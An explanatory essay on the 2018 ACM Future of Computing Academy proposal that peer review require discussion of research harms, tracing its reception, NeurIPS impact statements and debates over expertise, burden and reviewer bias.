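# The Debate over the 2018 ACM Future of Computing Academy Proposal on Peer Review and the Harms of Computing

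## What the proposal asked for and how it was first received

In "It's Time to Do Something", a blog post of 29 March 2018, twelve computing researchers proposed a change to peer review, the assessment of a paper or grant application by other researchers before publication or funding. They argued that reviewers should require authors to discuss the possible harms of their work as well as its benefits. The twelve belonged to the Future of Computing Academy (FCA), a group of younger professionals within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Their post contributed to a debate about whether researchers can foresee the effects of their work, and whether reviewers should hold them to it. The debate took on practical importance in 2020, when NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required authors to write a statement about the possible benefits and harms of their work.

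### The ACM, its academy and the weight of conference review

The ACM is a professional society with about 100,000 members and annual expenses of close to $50 million, according to Moshe Vardi's 2022 column *An Association of the Members, by the Members, for the Members*. Vardi, a senior editor of the society's magazine, Communications of the ACM, traces the Future of Computing Academy (FCA) to a worry that the membership was ageing and that younger people in computing saw little reason to join. The ACM's president announced the FCA in the magazine early in 2017. Members would typically be in their twenties or early thirties when they applied, would elect their own executive committee, and were to treat membership as a service commitment, not an award. The first class had 46 members, originally from 19 countries, according to ROC HCI's *Hoque an inaugural member of Future of Computing Academy*.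 Ehsan Hoque later became one of the proposal's twelve authors. The president set the first meeting for 25 June 2017 in San Francisco.

The academy could propose and test ideas, but it made no rules for the ACM's conferences. In *Engaging Future Generations of ACM Leaders*, a letter she wrote as ACM president in late 2019, Pancake described the academy's members as running pilot projects that the society might later adopt, and reported 36 new members that year. The ACM Council dissolved the academy with effect from September 2021. Vardi blames a leadership that wanted change in principle but balked at it in practice, though he says the people he asked gave conflicting explanations. He does not connect the dissolution with the proposal on peer review. He was not a neutral observer. The twelve authors thank him for his part in their discussions, and the ACM's leaders had met his own recommendations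 on social responsibility with what he calls "a thundering silence".

Peer review has a strong influence in computing because of where computer scientists publish. *Can we improve the journal review process in computer science?* (2014), a blog post on the field's reviewing habits, explains that most areas of computing rely on conferences rather than journals. A conference paper counts as a full publication. A programme committee accepts or rejects a heavy load of submissions against a tight deadline, and acceptances at leading conferences weigh heavily in hiring and promotion. A doctoral student whose paper is rejected usually has to wait for another conference's deadline. Authors therefore tend to supply what reviewers demand, and a new demand can change how a whole field writes without any regulation.

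### The diagnosis and the rule

Brent Hecht, the lead author and a professor at Northwestern University, was making the case before the academy first met. In *The 2016 U.S. Election and HCI*, a set of slides for a panel at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, Hecht (2017) told colleagues that they could no longer assume their effects on society were always positive. He argued that they needed to take the negative effects seriously in papers and grant applications, and also when reviewing, where they had to be "fair and fact-based".

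Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2018), in *It's Time to Do Something*, turned that advice into a rule. They argued that computing researchers advertise the benefits they expect from an invention and leave out the damage, even as the news fills with accounts of eroded privacy, threats to democracy and jobs at risk from automation. They called this gap "a serious and embarrassing intellectual lapse" and compared it to doctors writing about a treatment's benefits and ignoring its side effects. The comparison is a little generous to computing, since medical researchers can observe side effects in the patients they treat, while a computer scientist would often have to predict effects on people who were never in the study. But the charge was well timed, as the paper cites *New York Times* reports, then less than two weeks old, on Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy at the centre of a scandal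 over the misuse of Facebook users' data.

After several months of discussion, the group chose peer review as the remedy because research already had to pass through it. The group proposed that reviewers require papers and proposals to "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". "Broader impacts" means the effects of research on society beyond its technical contribution, and the US National Science Foundation already used the phrase for one of its criteria for judging grant applications. The group suggested that papers include a section with that name. It hypothesized that researchers would think harder about harm, and that the harms they wrote down would encourage other people to do research and make policy to reduce them.

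The word "reasonable" matters a great deal because almost any technology could eventually have almost any effect. Hecht and colleagues proposed significant media coverage as a first threshold. If the press had reported widely on a type of harm, an author working on the technology in question would be expected to include it. The main attraction of this standard is that authors and reviewers can both check it. Its weakness is that a paper introducing a wholly new kind of technology would face the lightest duty, because no journalist would yet have written about its possible harms.

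### Misleading papers, harmful papers and harmful grant proposals

Under the proposal, reviewers could reject a paper that misstated its impacts, for instance by listing the benefits and omitting a well-known risk. The author could fix this by rewriting the paper. Hecht and colleagues still wanted a paper published if it described its harms properly, even when those harms looked likely to outweigh the benefits. They were much stricter about funding, and wanted reviewers to judge a grant proposal very critically if it seemed likely to do net harm, even if it was candid about the risks.

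The difference makes sense because a grant reviewer decides whether the work should happen at all, while a paper reaches its reviewer after the work is done. At that point, a published account of the work's dangers at least gives others something to act on.

One of the proposal's examples of this distinction is an imaginary conference paper that applies data science to people's behaviour or social media posts to predict illness. The paper promises earlier diagnosis and treatment, and might show how changes in people's movements or social media use indicate when a health service could step in. Under the norms of 2018, Hecht and colleagues wrote, such a paper might admit some limits of its method but would almost certainly ignore the consequences of tracking large numbers of people and sharing their data, such as threats to national security and unequal insurance coverage. They added that the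 data would come from people who already have internet access and personal devices, so the resulting models of illness would fit those people best.

Reviewers following the proposal would reject this paper "for inaccurately representing the broader impacts" of the research. To pass review, the paper would have to discuss privacy, security and discrimination rigorously. Arguing that the work does more good than harm, and saying what further research or policy would be needed to make that true, would also be "advisable (although not required)". Because this argument would be optional, the decision on a paper would not depend on a verdict about its net effect.

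The example's sources also show how the media threshold might work. For the dangers to security and insurance, the proposal cites a *Washington Post* report on lawmakers' questions about the fitness company Strava, whose map of users' activity had revealed military sites, and an opinion piece by Cathy O'Neil on the hidden cost of free health trackers. A reviewer could have cited either in a review. They are weaker support for the proposal's further claim that these harms "put millions of lives at risk", and a rigorous reviewer might have asked for more evidence.

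The grant example concerns robots that would automate home care for older and disabled people. The applicants would promise lower costs and less repetitive work without mentioning job losses in a sector that employed over a million people in the United States. Hecht and colleagues thought this omission especially serious in publicly funded research, since care workers might be paying, through their taxes, for work that threatened their income. Under the proposal, the applicants would have to discuss job losses rigorously and argue convincingly either that the project does net good or that some specified additional work would make it do so. Funding would depend on this argument about net benefit, which was optional for the health paper.

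A shorter example concerns research further removed from the harm. Better storage and faster graphics processors, which handle large volumes of computation, have made it cheap for companies to collect everything they can about their users and keep it indefinitely. Hecht and colleagues wanted researchers working on such hardware to consider the risk to privacy in their papers, and to list technical and legal ways to reduce it, such as tools that automate compliance with the European Union's data protection law. This example requires the broadest reading of "reasonable" of any in the proposal, because an engineer who designs a storage system doesn't collect the data and may well have no contact with the company that does.

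The authors also asked the technology press to act as a gatekeeper alongside the reviewers. Journalists choose which research a wider public hears about, so a reporter might still question a researcher about harms after lenient reviewers had accepted the paper. Under the proposal, past press coverage also determined which harms an author had to address.

The post belonged to a series called "FCA Discussions", and a note at the end explained that posts in the series were meant to start discussion and were not final, formal recommendations. The twelve asked for comments and included replies to objections they expected. In the same closing passage, though, they encouraged reviewers to adopt the recommendations where possible for papers already in their queues, and to write in about the experience. The ACM had not adopted the recommendations, so reviewers who did this would have been applying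 a standard unknown to the people who had submitted the papers.

### The reception in 2018

Few reactions were published in 2018, and the best-known came about four months after the post. *Nature* interviewed Hecht in July. On 30 July, the newsletter Import AI led with the proposal under a supportive headline, *Why researchers should explore the potential negative effects of their work* (Clark, 2018). Jack Clark, then strategy and communications director at OpenAI, linked the proposal to what he called the "omni-use" nature of AI. He wrote that a system that recognises people in many poses can also be used to watch them, and that navigation software for disaster response can turn a consumer drone or vehicle into a weapon.

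The fullest contemporary report is Axios' *Confronting demons of the computer age*, published on 12 August 2018. Its reporter described a shift that was "roiling typically cocooned computer scientists", called the ACM group's proposal the highest-profile push of its kind, and attributed the timing to worry about advances in AI and about technology's part in the 2016 US election. According to Axios, the proposal had provoked a "lengthy, combative" thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The article quotes one commenter who thought engineers lacked the tools for the job and objected to giving it to them at all: "Engineers are not philosophers and should not be placed in this role." One comment does not show how opinion in the thread was divided.

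Zhedong Zheng, a doctoral student at the University of Technology Sydney, told Axios that bad actors can always misuse new technology and that researchers "cannot control them". He worked on re-identification, which means tracking a person from one camera's footage to another's, and which could serve a repressive government or help a mother find a lost child. Axios presented him among opponents of greater oversight in general, so his remark is weak evidence of his view on a required section in a paper.

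The same caution applies to the supporters. Clark strongly backed the proposal's aim. He told Axios that the field had to regain public trust by showing that it was conscious of its effects, and he called the reluctance to engage with them an "abdicating of responsibility that is frankly shocking". But he did not discuss, in the article or in his newsletter, whether a reviewer should be able to reject a paper for describing its harms poorly.

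Joseph Redmon, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, called the same reluctance a sign of moral laziness, and he had already acted on that view. Redmon and Farhadi (2018) ended *YOLOv3*, an April 2018 report on a fast system for detecting objects in images, by asking what people would do with such detectors. They noted that many researchers in the area worked at Google and Facebook and that the military was another major funder, and they disclosed in a footnote that the Office of Naval Research and Google paid for their work. They wrote that researchers owe it to the world to ask what damage their work may be causing and to look for ways to reduce it.

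The note was probably not a result of the FCA's proposal, although it appeared within weeks of the post. Redmon and Farhadi do not cite the proposal, and Redmon told Axios that he added the passage after a member of the military approached him at a conference, excited about using the algorithm to analyse drone footage. It is also unclear whether the passage would have met the proposed standard. It is frank about who might misuse the system, but it is only a few joking paragraphs long and offers no remedy.

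In a July speech that Axios quotes, Hecht said that computer scientists could one day tell their grandchildren that they "were just doing our jobs", probably like people in the oil and tobacco industries, or that theirs was the generation that took responsibility. The comparison goes further than the post, which had described a lapse in how researchers write that a better-informed author could correct. Invoking tobacco suggests an industry that knew about the damage and carried on.

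Later academic writers remembered a warmer reception. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a long report on AI risk, quotes the post at length as a story "already well told". Sturdee, Lindley and colleagues (2021), in *Consequences, Schmonsequences!*, a plan for a CHI workshop, call the proposal "well received and much discussed", though they add that leading publications had not taken it up. By then NeurIPS had required impact statements and linked to the post from its web page, as *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes. The workshop's organisers were not detached observers, since one chaired the FCA at the time and another was a member. They also worked in human-computer interaction, Hecht's own field, where the social effects of technology were already a normal subject of research. "Combative"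 and "well received" may both be accurate, because the first describes a public forum of programmers in 2018 and the second describes how sympathetic academics saw the reception three years later, though neither is based on a count of opinions.

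## Can authors and reviewers judge the effects of research?

The Hacker News commenter who objected that engineers are not philosophers also gave a practical reason, "We do not have the tools to do it." Zhedong Zheng complained in the same Axios article of August 2018 that researchers cannot control what other people do with new technology. These objections need different answers. If engineers lack the tools, training or outside help might supply them, but philosophers would do no better than engineers if nobody can foresee what others will do with an invention.

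### Expertise

Hecht and colleagues answered four objections in advance: that the uses of a technology are hard to predict, that authors and reviewers would disagree about what counts as a harm, that standards would take time to form, and that some authors would paste in boilerplate. They did not address the objection that computer scientists are the wrong people to judge the effects of research. They came closest with a remark about Kumail Nanjiani, a comedian known for the television series *Silicon Valley*, who had complained on Twitter that the makers of "scary" technologies gave no thought to their dangers. If he could think about these dangers, they wrote, "so can we".

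That is a good reply to the claim that engineers can't think of any harms. But Hecht and colleagues wanted reviewers to stop accepting vague arguments and require strong support for every impact an author described, and a comedian's unease about a gadget would not meet that standard.

In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) examined the 2020 NeurIPS requirement, citing the 2018 proposal mainly for the benefits such rules might bring. They argued that anticipating social effects takes expertise in the relevant ethical and social disciplines, good theory and careful study of evidence. They suggested that asking a computer scientist for a statement on society might be as inappropriate as asking a social scientist whether a computer could feasibly implement a concept such as fairness. They also warned that researchers might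 come to believe a short statement can capture all the consequences of their work, which would trivialise ethics, and that shallow assessments could become more common than serious ones.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because computer scientists already write about society whenever they promise that their work will benefit it. A social scientist who claimed that a fairness standard was easy to compute would also need to give readers some evidence. The worry about trivialisation is also a prediction, and Prunkl and colleagues gave no example of it coming true. They did not want to abandon impact statements. They thought AI researchers were well placed to anticipate how their own methods might be used and how they might fail, and they wanted conferences to offer authors guidance and access to experts.

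Williams and Gilbert (2019), in *Cyborg Perspectives on Computing Research Reform*, had already raised a narrower doubt about the 2018 proposal. They questioned whether most researchers know enough about history or activist movements to recognise harms to marginalised people. They drew on feminist theory and disability studies, especially the idea of "situated knowledges", which holds that what people can know depends on their position in the world. If they are right, a course in moral philosophy would not help much, because researchers would still lack acquaintance with the people at risk.

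One of the proposal's examples supports them. Hecht and colleagues imagined a device that lets disabled people do something alone that used to require a helper. They pointed out that the helper might lose a job and the user might lose valued company. As a partial remedy, they suggested tools for social support at a distance, citing earlier studies co-written by Lana Yarosh, one of the twelve. A reviewer who had never worked with users of such devices could easily have missed the loss of company.

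Hecht and colleagues suggested a way around the problem. They expected authors to support claims about impact with research from outside computing and articles in reputable media, and hoped the rule would bring computer scientists into contact with social science. Authors would then need to find relevant expertise, but not necessarily have it themselves.

The closest thing to a trial of this idea comes from nanoscience. Prunkl and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Owen and Goldberg of researchers who applied for grants from a British public funder. The applicants had to submit a risk register, which listed possible environmental, health and social impacts and any ethical concerns. Most wrote about fairly minor risks such as laboratory safety. Very few addressed environmental impacts, and none addressed future effects on society. In interviews, they said they lacked guidance on which assessment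 methods to use and felt "out of their depth".

The applicants who engaged more with larger impacts had involved specialists from other disciplines. This gives some support to the view that outside help improves how applicants consider impacts, but these applicants may have cared more about the question from the start. Prunkl and colleagues give no counts, so the size of the difference is unclear.

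Some researchers also confuse the later effects of research on society with research integrity and the welfare of human subjects. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2025), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, interviewed 25 computing researchers with experience at 12 technology companies. All but two made this mistake, including people working in sociology and responsible AI. One participant, asked about a time the team had tried to assess harm to society, described protecting the privacy of study participants, and saw the difference only after the interviewers clarified the question.

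This confusion can lead researchers to think that somebody else has already checked. For *That's important, but...* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists, half of them professors and half doctoral students or postdocs, at ten North American institutions. Several relied on their institutional review board (IRB), the committee that checks research for risks to its human subjects, to catch unintended consequences. But US regulations bar IRBs from considering effects on society at large. Some doctoral students assumed that their advisers would have foreseen any trouble, while several professors believed that ethics courses had prepared the students. One new professor felt responsible but "so incredibly ill-equipped to do anything useful about it".

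### Checking disclosure without judging harm

Reviewers come from the same community as authors, so they have the same gaps in their knowledge. In 2020 Hecht published advice for NeurIPS authors that seemed to make the reviewers' task easier. According to Hecht, the 2018 proposal asked reviewers to evaluate submissions on the "rigor with which they disclose their impacts", not on the impacts themselves. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern, quotes the advice in *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment* (2020), a blog post on the conference's new rule.

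This is a fair reading of what the proposal says about papers, but not of what it says about grants. For papers, Hecht and colleagues wrote that in many cases an author and a reviewer need not agree on whether an effect was good or bad, as long as the author listed it. For grants, the reviewer had to form a view of the net effect. Hecht and colleagues recommended a "big tent" approach to those cases, giving applicants the benefit of the doubt until the field had developed its own standards.

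Even for papers, the distinction holds only in part. A reviewer with no special knowledge can check whether a stated harm is backed by evidence and whether the cited source supports the claim. Harms that the author left out are much harder to catch. Reviewers notice a missing citation because they know the literature, but to notice a missing harm they would have to know something about harms. Omissions also matter most under the proposal, since its imaginary health paper failed for leaving out the dangers of tracking people. The media threshold helps because anyone can search the news, but it would help less with the harms that worried Williams and Gilbert, which the press may report late or not at all.

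Ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021 show that judging a paper can require knowing the history of its data. Ordinary reviewers that year could flag a paper for ethics review, and Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues read the 96 available ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers, for *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022). One ethics reviewer noted that the Penn94 dataset had caused controversy over privacy when it first appeared, and thought the paper should have mentioned this. A reader who did not know the dataset's history would not have noticed the omission. Another reviewer asked for the removal of a collection of images that its creators had already retracted. The paper's authors agreed and explained that they had used it only because an earlier paper had.

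Liu and colleagues also compared the concerns of ordinary reviewers with those of ethics reviewers, and found them consistent in 86 of the 96 ethics reviews (89.6%). The measure was lenient, because an ethics review counted as consistent if it mentioned at least one of the flagged issues or if the ordinary reviewer had given no reason for the flag. A bigger problem is that ethics reviewers saw only papers that an ordinary reviewer had flagged, so the figure doesn't measure harms that ordinary reviewers missed completely. To measure those, a conference would have to send its ethics reviewers a random sample of unflagged papers.

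Prunkl and colleagues cite five studies, dating from 1982 to 2005, as evidence that IRBs vary widely in how they evaluate research, even though an IRB considers only the risks to the people in a study. Reviewers of broader impacts would have a much larger question and less practice at answering it, so they would probably vary at least as much. Their reviews may still be worthwhile, since surveys cited by Prunkl and colleagues suggest that researchers generally regard IRBs as useful and necessary despite the inconsistency.

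Disagreement is harder to manage when a field has not settled its norms. In 2015 the programme committee of SIGCOMM, an ACM conference on networking, considered a paper on internet censorship whose authors had used the browsers of thousands of people to test access to websites, without those people's knowledge or consent. After long debates the committee published the paper with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy. The harm lay in the study itself, where it was easiest to see, and the reviewers had noticed the problem, but they had no agreed view of what to do about it.

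Hullman found another weakness in separating disclosure from harm. In 2020, NeurIPS told reviewers to check only whether authors had discussed their work's impacts adequately, but it also let them flag a paper for ethical concerns. A reviewer who had noticed nothing wrong might learn of a danger from a candid impact statement and flag the paper. If ethics reviewers then recommended rejection, the conference could still say that it had not rejected the paper for its statement. Hullman concluded that an author who privately knew of a problem might be slightly safer keeping quiet. Her criticism concerns the NeurIPS procedure. Reviewers who followed the 2018 proposal would have accepted a paper that described its harms properly, so authors would have had less reason to hide harms from them.

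### Citing the critics

In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), Hullman proposed that authors make up for their lack of expertise by discussing harms alongside related work and citing existing critical research on those harms. They would add their own thoughts only where they saw something the critics had missed. She thought it contradictory to say that consequences need careful reflection and then expect people who have never considered them to describe them well. But every author already knows how to find and cite relevant research.

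Her suggestion resembles the 2018 proposal, because Hecht and colleagues also wanted citations to work outside computing. The main difference is that Hullman would start from the critics' work, while Hecht and colleagues would have had authors set out the impacts and then find support for them. Priyanka Nanayakkara, who had led studies of impact statements with Hullman, read a draft and pointed out that rules of this kind rest on the assumption that authors are uniquely placed to comment on harm before anyone deploys their work. Hullman accepted that authors know the details better than most critics do, but thought they often lacked the training and the incentive to use that knowledge.

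A commenter on the post replied that the suggestion would lead to "citation manufacturing and logrolling at scale". Authors close to a deadline would cite any critical paper they could find, and others would copy the citation regardless of the paper's quality. Researchers would rush to write the standard critique of each popular technique to collect citations. The commenter said this was already happening in deep learning, where authors cite a few critical papers from around 2020 and ignore better, newer ones. Novel research might have no critical literature to cite.

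Hullman conceded that the requirement could create an industry of its own and more work for authors. She was less pessimistic about the overall effect because she assumed that authors of low-risk papers could still decline to discuss impacts. She also said that she did not advocate impact statements and only wanted to improve a requirement that would probably remain. The commenter's point about novelty is the hardest to answer, and the media threshold has the same weakness. An experiment could settle the point about token citations. Hullman noted that researchers could compare statements written as part of related work with those in a separate section, but neither she nor the commenter offered such a comparison.

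### Prediction

Zheng's remark about misuse concerns whether researchers can control how their work is used, rather than whether they can foresee it. The dangers of his own research, on tracking a person from camera to camera, are not hard to foresee, but he could not stop a repressive government from using it. The 2018 proposal did not require him to. It would have had him describe the danger, and encouraged him to suggest technical or legal measures that other people could take.

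Blaming bad actors can also distract researchers from harms they could do more about. Liu and colleagues studied a random sample of 231 impact statements from NeurIPS 2021, when the conference encouraged authors to discuss negative effects but did not require it. Authors wrote about malicious users in 33 statements (14%) and about use outside the intended setting in 41 (18%). They proposed a way to reduce the harm in only 26 (11%), and had put one into practice in five. Liu and colleagues worried that writing such statements might strengthen researchers' belief that they can't control the consequences. But an author who warns of malicious users may just be describing the most likely danger. Still, Liu and colleagues' advice to consider what well-meaning users might do wrong is sensible, because a designer can often make an accident less likely.

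Two of the researchers interviewed by Deng and colleagues at first considered an assessment of their work unnecessary. One, a computational biologist, could think only of bioweapons and was sure the government would notice anyone making them. The other worked on virtual and augmented reality at a financial technology company, and trusted regulation and the company's security engineers and lawyers to deal with any trouble. Both changed their minds after working through a draft template that asked about intended uses, the people affected and possible harms. Each found ways that someone could misuse the work by accident, and agreed that these were worth writing down. They had been confident because they hadn't looked for such problems, though two people are not many, and nobody checked whether the accidents they thought of were likely.

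The prediction objection is more serious for basic research. Prunkl and colleagues note that a single machine learning technique may have very many applications, and that even social scientists and ethicists who specialise in anticipating social effects find this difficult. More expertise would not remove the difficulty, because someone who improves a general method for training models cannot know everything that others will build with it, and a list of everything they might build would be useless.

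Hecht and colleagues had two replies to the problem of uncertainty. The first was that claims of benefit are forecasts too. Computing researchers routinely justify their work by the good it will do, and large grant proposals do so explicitly, so in their words, "we are already bearing this cost, it is just implicit". This argument is strong against authors who want to predict only good effects, but weaker against those who make no predictions. An author accused of inconsistency could simply delete the promised benefits, which would make the paper more honest without anyone having thought about harm.

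Their second reply was that many harms were foreseeable. They wrote that it had been "obvious many years ago" that driverless cars could severely disrupt the job market, and they said the same of many harmful uses of social media, the sharing economy and GANs, a type of model that can generate realistic images. These examples show that researchers could have raised the concerns earlier. They are weaker evidence that researchers can predict harms accurately, because Hecht and colleagues chose them in 2018 from harms already in the news and left out any warnings that had come to nothing. The large job losses from driverless cars had not happened yet. A rule that only asks authors to discuss reasonable possibilities does not depend on accurate prediction, but a grant reviewer who has to decide whether a project will do net harm needs something closer to a forecast.

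Do and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers about the unintended consequences of their work. All 20 thought it important to consider such consequences, but none looked for them proactively. Ten said they did not spend enough time thinking about them, and four said they spent none. Eighteen had seen their own work produce unintended consequences after testing or deployment. This is not a rate of harm across computing, because Do and colleagues chose people whose applied work could reach the public, and told them that unintended consequences could be good as well as bad. It also doesn't show that the consequences were unpredictable, because nobody had systematically tried to predict them.

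One of their participants changed research topics after strangers on Reddit watched a video of the project and raised a problem the participant had not considered. Another released a prototype demo, expecting little interest, and the public entered more than a million inputs designed to make it fail. The first participant might have learned of the problem before publication by showing the video to a few outsiders. The second team would probably have needed to release the system to the public, which is hard to do just to write a paragraph for a reviewer.

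## Would the rule burden authors, bias reviews or deter research?

Hecht and colleagues called their recommendation "a small change to the peer review process". None of the objections they answered in advance concerned the time authors would spend on the new section.

### Time, space and guidance

The 2020 NeurIPS requirement gave researchers some idea of the time involved. In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed people about writing their first statements. The two, who worked at the Montreal company Element AI, circulated an anonymous questionnaire through mailing lists, Slack channels and social media. Fifty people replied, most of them academics, and 74% had submitted a paper to the conference.

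A large majority of those who had submitted spent less than two hours on the statement, and almost half said it was not challenging. About 84% wrote it with their co-authors and no outside help. Some still resented it. One respondent called it "one more burden that falls on the shoulders of already overworked researchers", and another wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued being made to think about the question. Fifty-six percent of respondents said "broader impact" was not the right way to frame the requirement, and 44% said it was.

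Fifty volunteers cannot represent a conference that received more than 9,000 submissions, and people with strong feelings were probably more likely to reply. The finding on time is still plausible, because NeurIPS reported that most statements were about 100 words long. Even at two hours per statement, authors would have spent roughly 18,000 hours in total. That is a lot of work across the conference, but two hours is very little compared with the months that go into a paper.

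The 2018 proposal would have demanded more work from authors than the NeurIPS requirement did, because it set a higher standard of evidence and let reviewers reject a paper that fell short. NeurIPS told authors that it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, and more than three quarters of the submitters in the survey believed that the statements had played no part in decisions. One respondent admitted, "I wasn't particularly rigorous about it." The survey therefore measured the burden of a lighter rule, and some authors may have found the task easy because they did so little of it. Prunkl and colleagues had expected this, arguing that authors close to a deadline would work on the paper instead of the statement, especially if the statement hardly affected acceptance.

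Pedro Domingos, a retired computer science professor at the University of Washington, thought that discussing social impact was wasted effort for technical papers. In *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (The Spectator, 2020), he complained that every paper on speeding up an algorithm now needed a section on "the social goods and evils of this obscure technical advance". That overstates the NeurIPS rule, since the conference let authors write that a discussion did not apply if their work was very theoretical or general. A commenter on Hullman's 2024 post raised a better objection, that bad actors usually face only the burden of complying, which also falls on people who would never have done dangerous research.

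Page limits are easier to deal with. Sturdee and colleagues suggested that authors might feel they had no room to discuss consequences, but noted that many venues, including CHI, had recently dropped strict limits. ICML, another leading machine learning conference, later required a statement and did not count it towards the page limit. But extra pages do not help an author who thinks nobody will read them. For *REAL ML* (2022), Smith, Amershi and colleagues interviewed machine learning researchers about how they report the limitations of their work. One said a paper could have included two more pages on how poorly its dataset generalised across cultures and what that meant for society, but this "would probably be a waste of time" for the paper's audience.

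Respondents to the 2020 survey asked most clearly for guidance. Examples of good statements would have helped most, according to 92% of them, and guidelines came second. Among the researchers Do and colleagues interviewed, one asked for a collection of common past problems, and another suggested publicising award-winning papers that included ethical statements. Prunkl and colleagues saw a risk that authors would write poor statements if they had too little guidance and boilerplate if the guidance was very prescriptive.

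ICML supplied a boilerplate sentence that authors with little to discuss could use. As Hullman quotes it, the sentence said that their work had many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Hecht and colleagues had argued that even boilerplate would improve on papers that almost never considered harm. That is reasonable if the boilerplate names a harm, but ICML's sentence doesn't name one.

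### Bias in reviewing

Tapan Parikh published a reply to the proposal in 2018. According to Sturdee and colleagues, he raised the difficulty of keeping double-blind review fair, mediating between "hotly contested ideological positions", and preventing insiders from getting unfair assessments. They add that the last point overlaps with bias between sub-fields.

Their summary is brief, but the first problem could arise in double-blind review, where authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. A system's likely effects often depend on who paid for it and who will use it, but giving those details may reveal who wrote the paper. If an author withholds them, the reviewer has to judge the system's impacts without knowing its users. Insiders would presumably know which harms a field's reviewers currently worry about, and could mention those.

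The lenient "big tent" approach that Hecht and colleagues recommended would protect some papers from harsh reviewers. It would do less to prevent favouritism, because lenient reviewers can still be more generous to familiar work.

Their point that authors and reviewers often need not agree on whether an impact is good or bad helps with some political disputes. Two people who disagree about automation can both accept a paper whose author says automation will replace workers. But politics also influences which effects people think are worth listing and which remedies they support. One of the proposal's examples concerns crowdwork, in which companies pay people online, often very little, to do small tasks. Hecht and colleagues suggested that a researcher who built a new crowdwork system might advocate adapting minimum wage laws to cover these workers. An economist who opposed minimum wages could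 describe the low pay just as accurately and reject the remedy. A fair reviewer would have to accept both papers. The proposal's wording allows this, but it relies on the reviewer to judge whether the effects are described accurately without being swayed by the choice of remedy.

Hecht and colleagues admitted in their proposal that some papers and grant applications would "bear an unfair share of the transition costs" while norms formed, particularly over the meaning of "reasonable". They considered this unfairness minimal compared with the benefits and expected some of their own papers to suffer. But twelve people who supported the rule could not accept that unfairness on behalf of everyone else. A rejected paper also matters more to a doctoral student who needs it to graduate than to a professor with tenure. Discussing later conference rules in *Atomist or Holist?*, Greene, Dhurandhar and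 Shmueli (2022) similarly warned that vague ethical requirements could look like "a moving target" to a student trying to publish enough.

Sturdee and colleagues thought computing had been slow to take up the proposal because "we don't yet know how to do it well". Organisers had not even settled whether authors should publish their reflections in a named section or discuss them privately with reviewers. A private discussion might make authors more candid but would give policymakers and other researchers nothing to act on. Sturdee and colleagues planned a workshop on such questions for CHI in 2021. Participants would write about the possible harms of an existing paper in a text box like those on submission forms, then review one another's attempts, with an award for the one "Most Likely to Result in Paper Rejection". Their explanation for the slow uptake is plausible, but they offered no evidence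 that better instructions would have persuaded people who didn't want the rule.

The dispute over ideology grew much louder in December 2020, after NeurIPS used separate ethics reviewers, which the 2018 proposal had not suggested. GeekWire reported that Domingos objected to conferences policing the ethics of technical papers and asked on Twitter, "How do we guard against ideological biases in such reviews?" Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture, replied that qualitative methods have rigour and that ethical assessment can be generalisable. Her reply answers the charge that ethical judgement is arbitrary, but reviewers who use a rigorous method may still share one political outlook.

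Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, was more cautious in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021). He had recommended an ethics board for his field in 2014, mainly to handle plagiarism and disputes over credit. He could not tell what criteria NeurIPS had used to reject four papers. He thought there could be legitimate reasons, but he saw "a fine line to rejecting papers because you don't like the outcome".

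Greene and colleagues described another way an ethics review could go wrong. If researchers built a tool to explain a language model's behaviour and it revealed that the model was unfair, a reviewer might reject the paper for that unfairness, even though exposing it shows that the tool works. Greene and colleagues said they knew of several cases of research rejected or flagged over apparent ethical concerns, including from their own experience. They did not identify the papers, so readers cannot check whether the reviewers were wrong. As written, the 2018 proposal would have handled the language model example better, because a reviewer would only have asked the authors to discuss the unfairness.

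### Careers and the choice of project

Hecht and colleagues wanted harmful papers published if they described their harms properly, on the condition that the research community "more actively evaluate its members on their ethical decision-making" in choosing projects. This condition has received less attention than the rule itself. They argued that plagiarists rightly find it hard to get or keep a job, tenure or a promotion, and that the same should be true of someone who "continuously chooses to conduct anti-social research", however rigorous the research is.

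The comparison with plagiarism is weak. An investigator can lay two texts side by side, and universities have rules and hearings for deciding plagiarism cases. The proposal did not define "anti-social" or specify who would decide or how a researcher could appeal. The word "continuously" seems to exempt a researcher with one doubtful project, but it protects specialists less because their papers are usually all on the same kind of technology.

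A rule like this could change what people study even if no reviewer ever rejected a paper because of it. A student choosing a topic cannot know what a hiring committee will consider anti-social in five years, so the safe choice is to avoid any area that might be judged that way. A cautious student might avoid work like Zhedong Zheng's on tracking people between cameras, which has good uses as well as bad ones. The loss would not appear in a conference's figures, because the student would never submit the paper.

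The critics who explained this worry most fully were writing about later rules. Greene and colleagues attributed it to "atomists", their term for data scientists who think facts and values should be kept separate. One of the three authors identified as mostly atomist. On this view, ethics requirements make researchers defensive, which could have "a chilling effect on data science progress" and drive some work out of ethicists' sight. They gave the example of Fruit, a chess program released as open source in 2004. It played far worse than the best grandmasters, but other programmers improved on its ideas until their programs were almost unbeatable. The example shows that a flawed early version can be valuable, but it is poor evidence about ethics rules because Fruit's flaw was weak chess, which would have given an ethics reviewer no reason to stop it.

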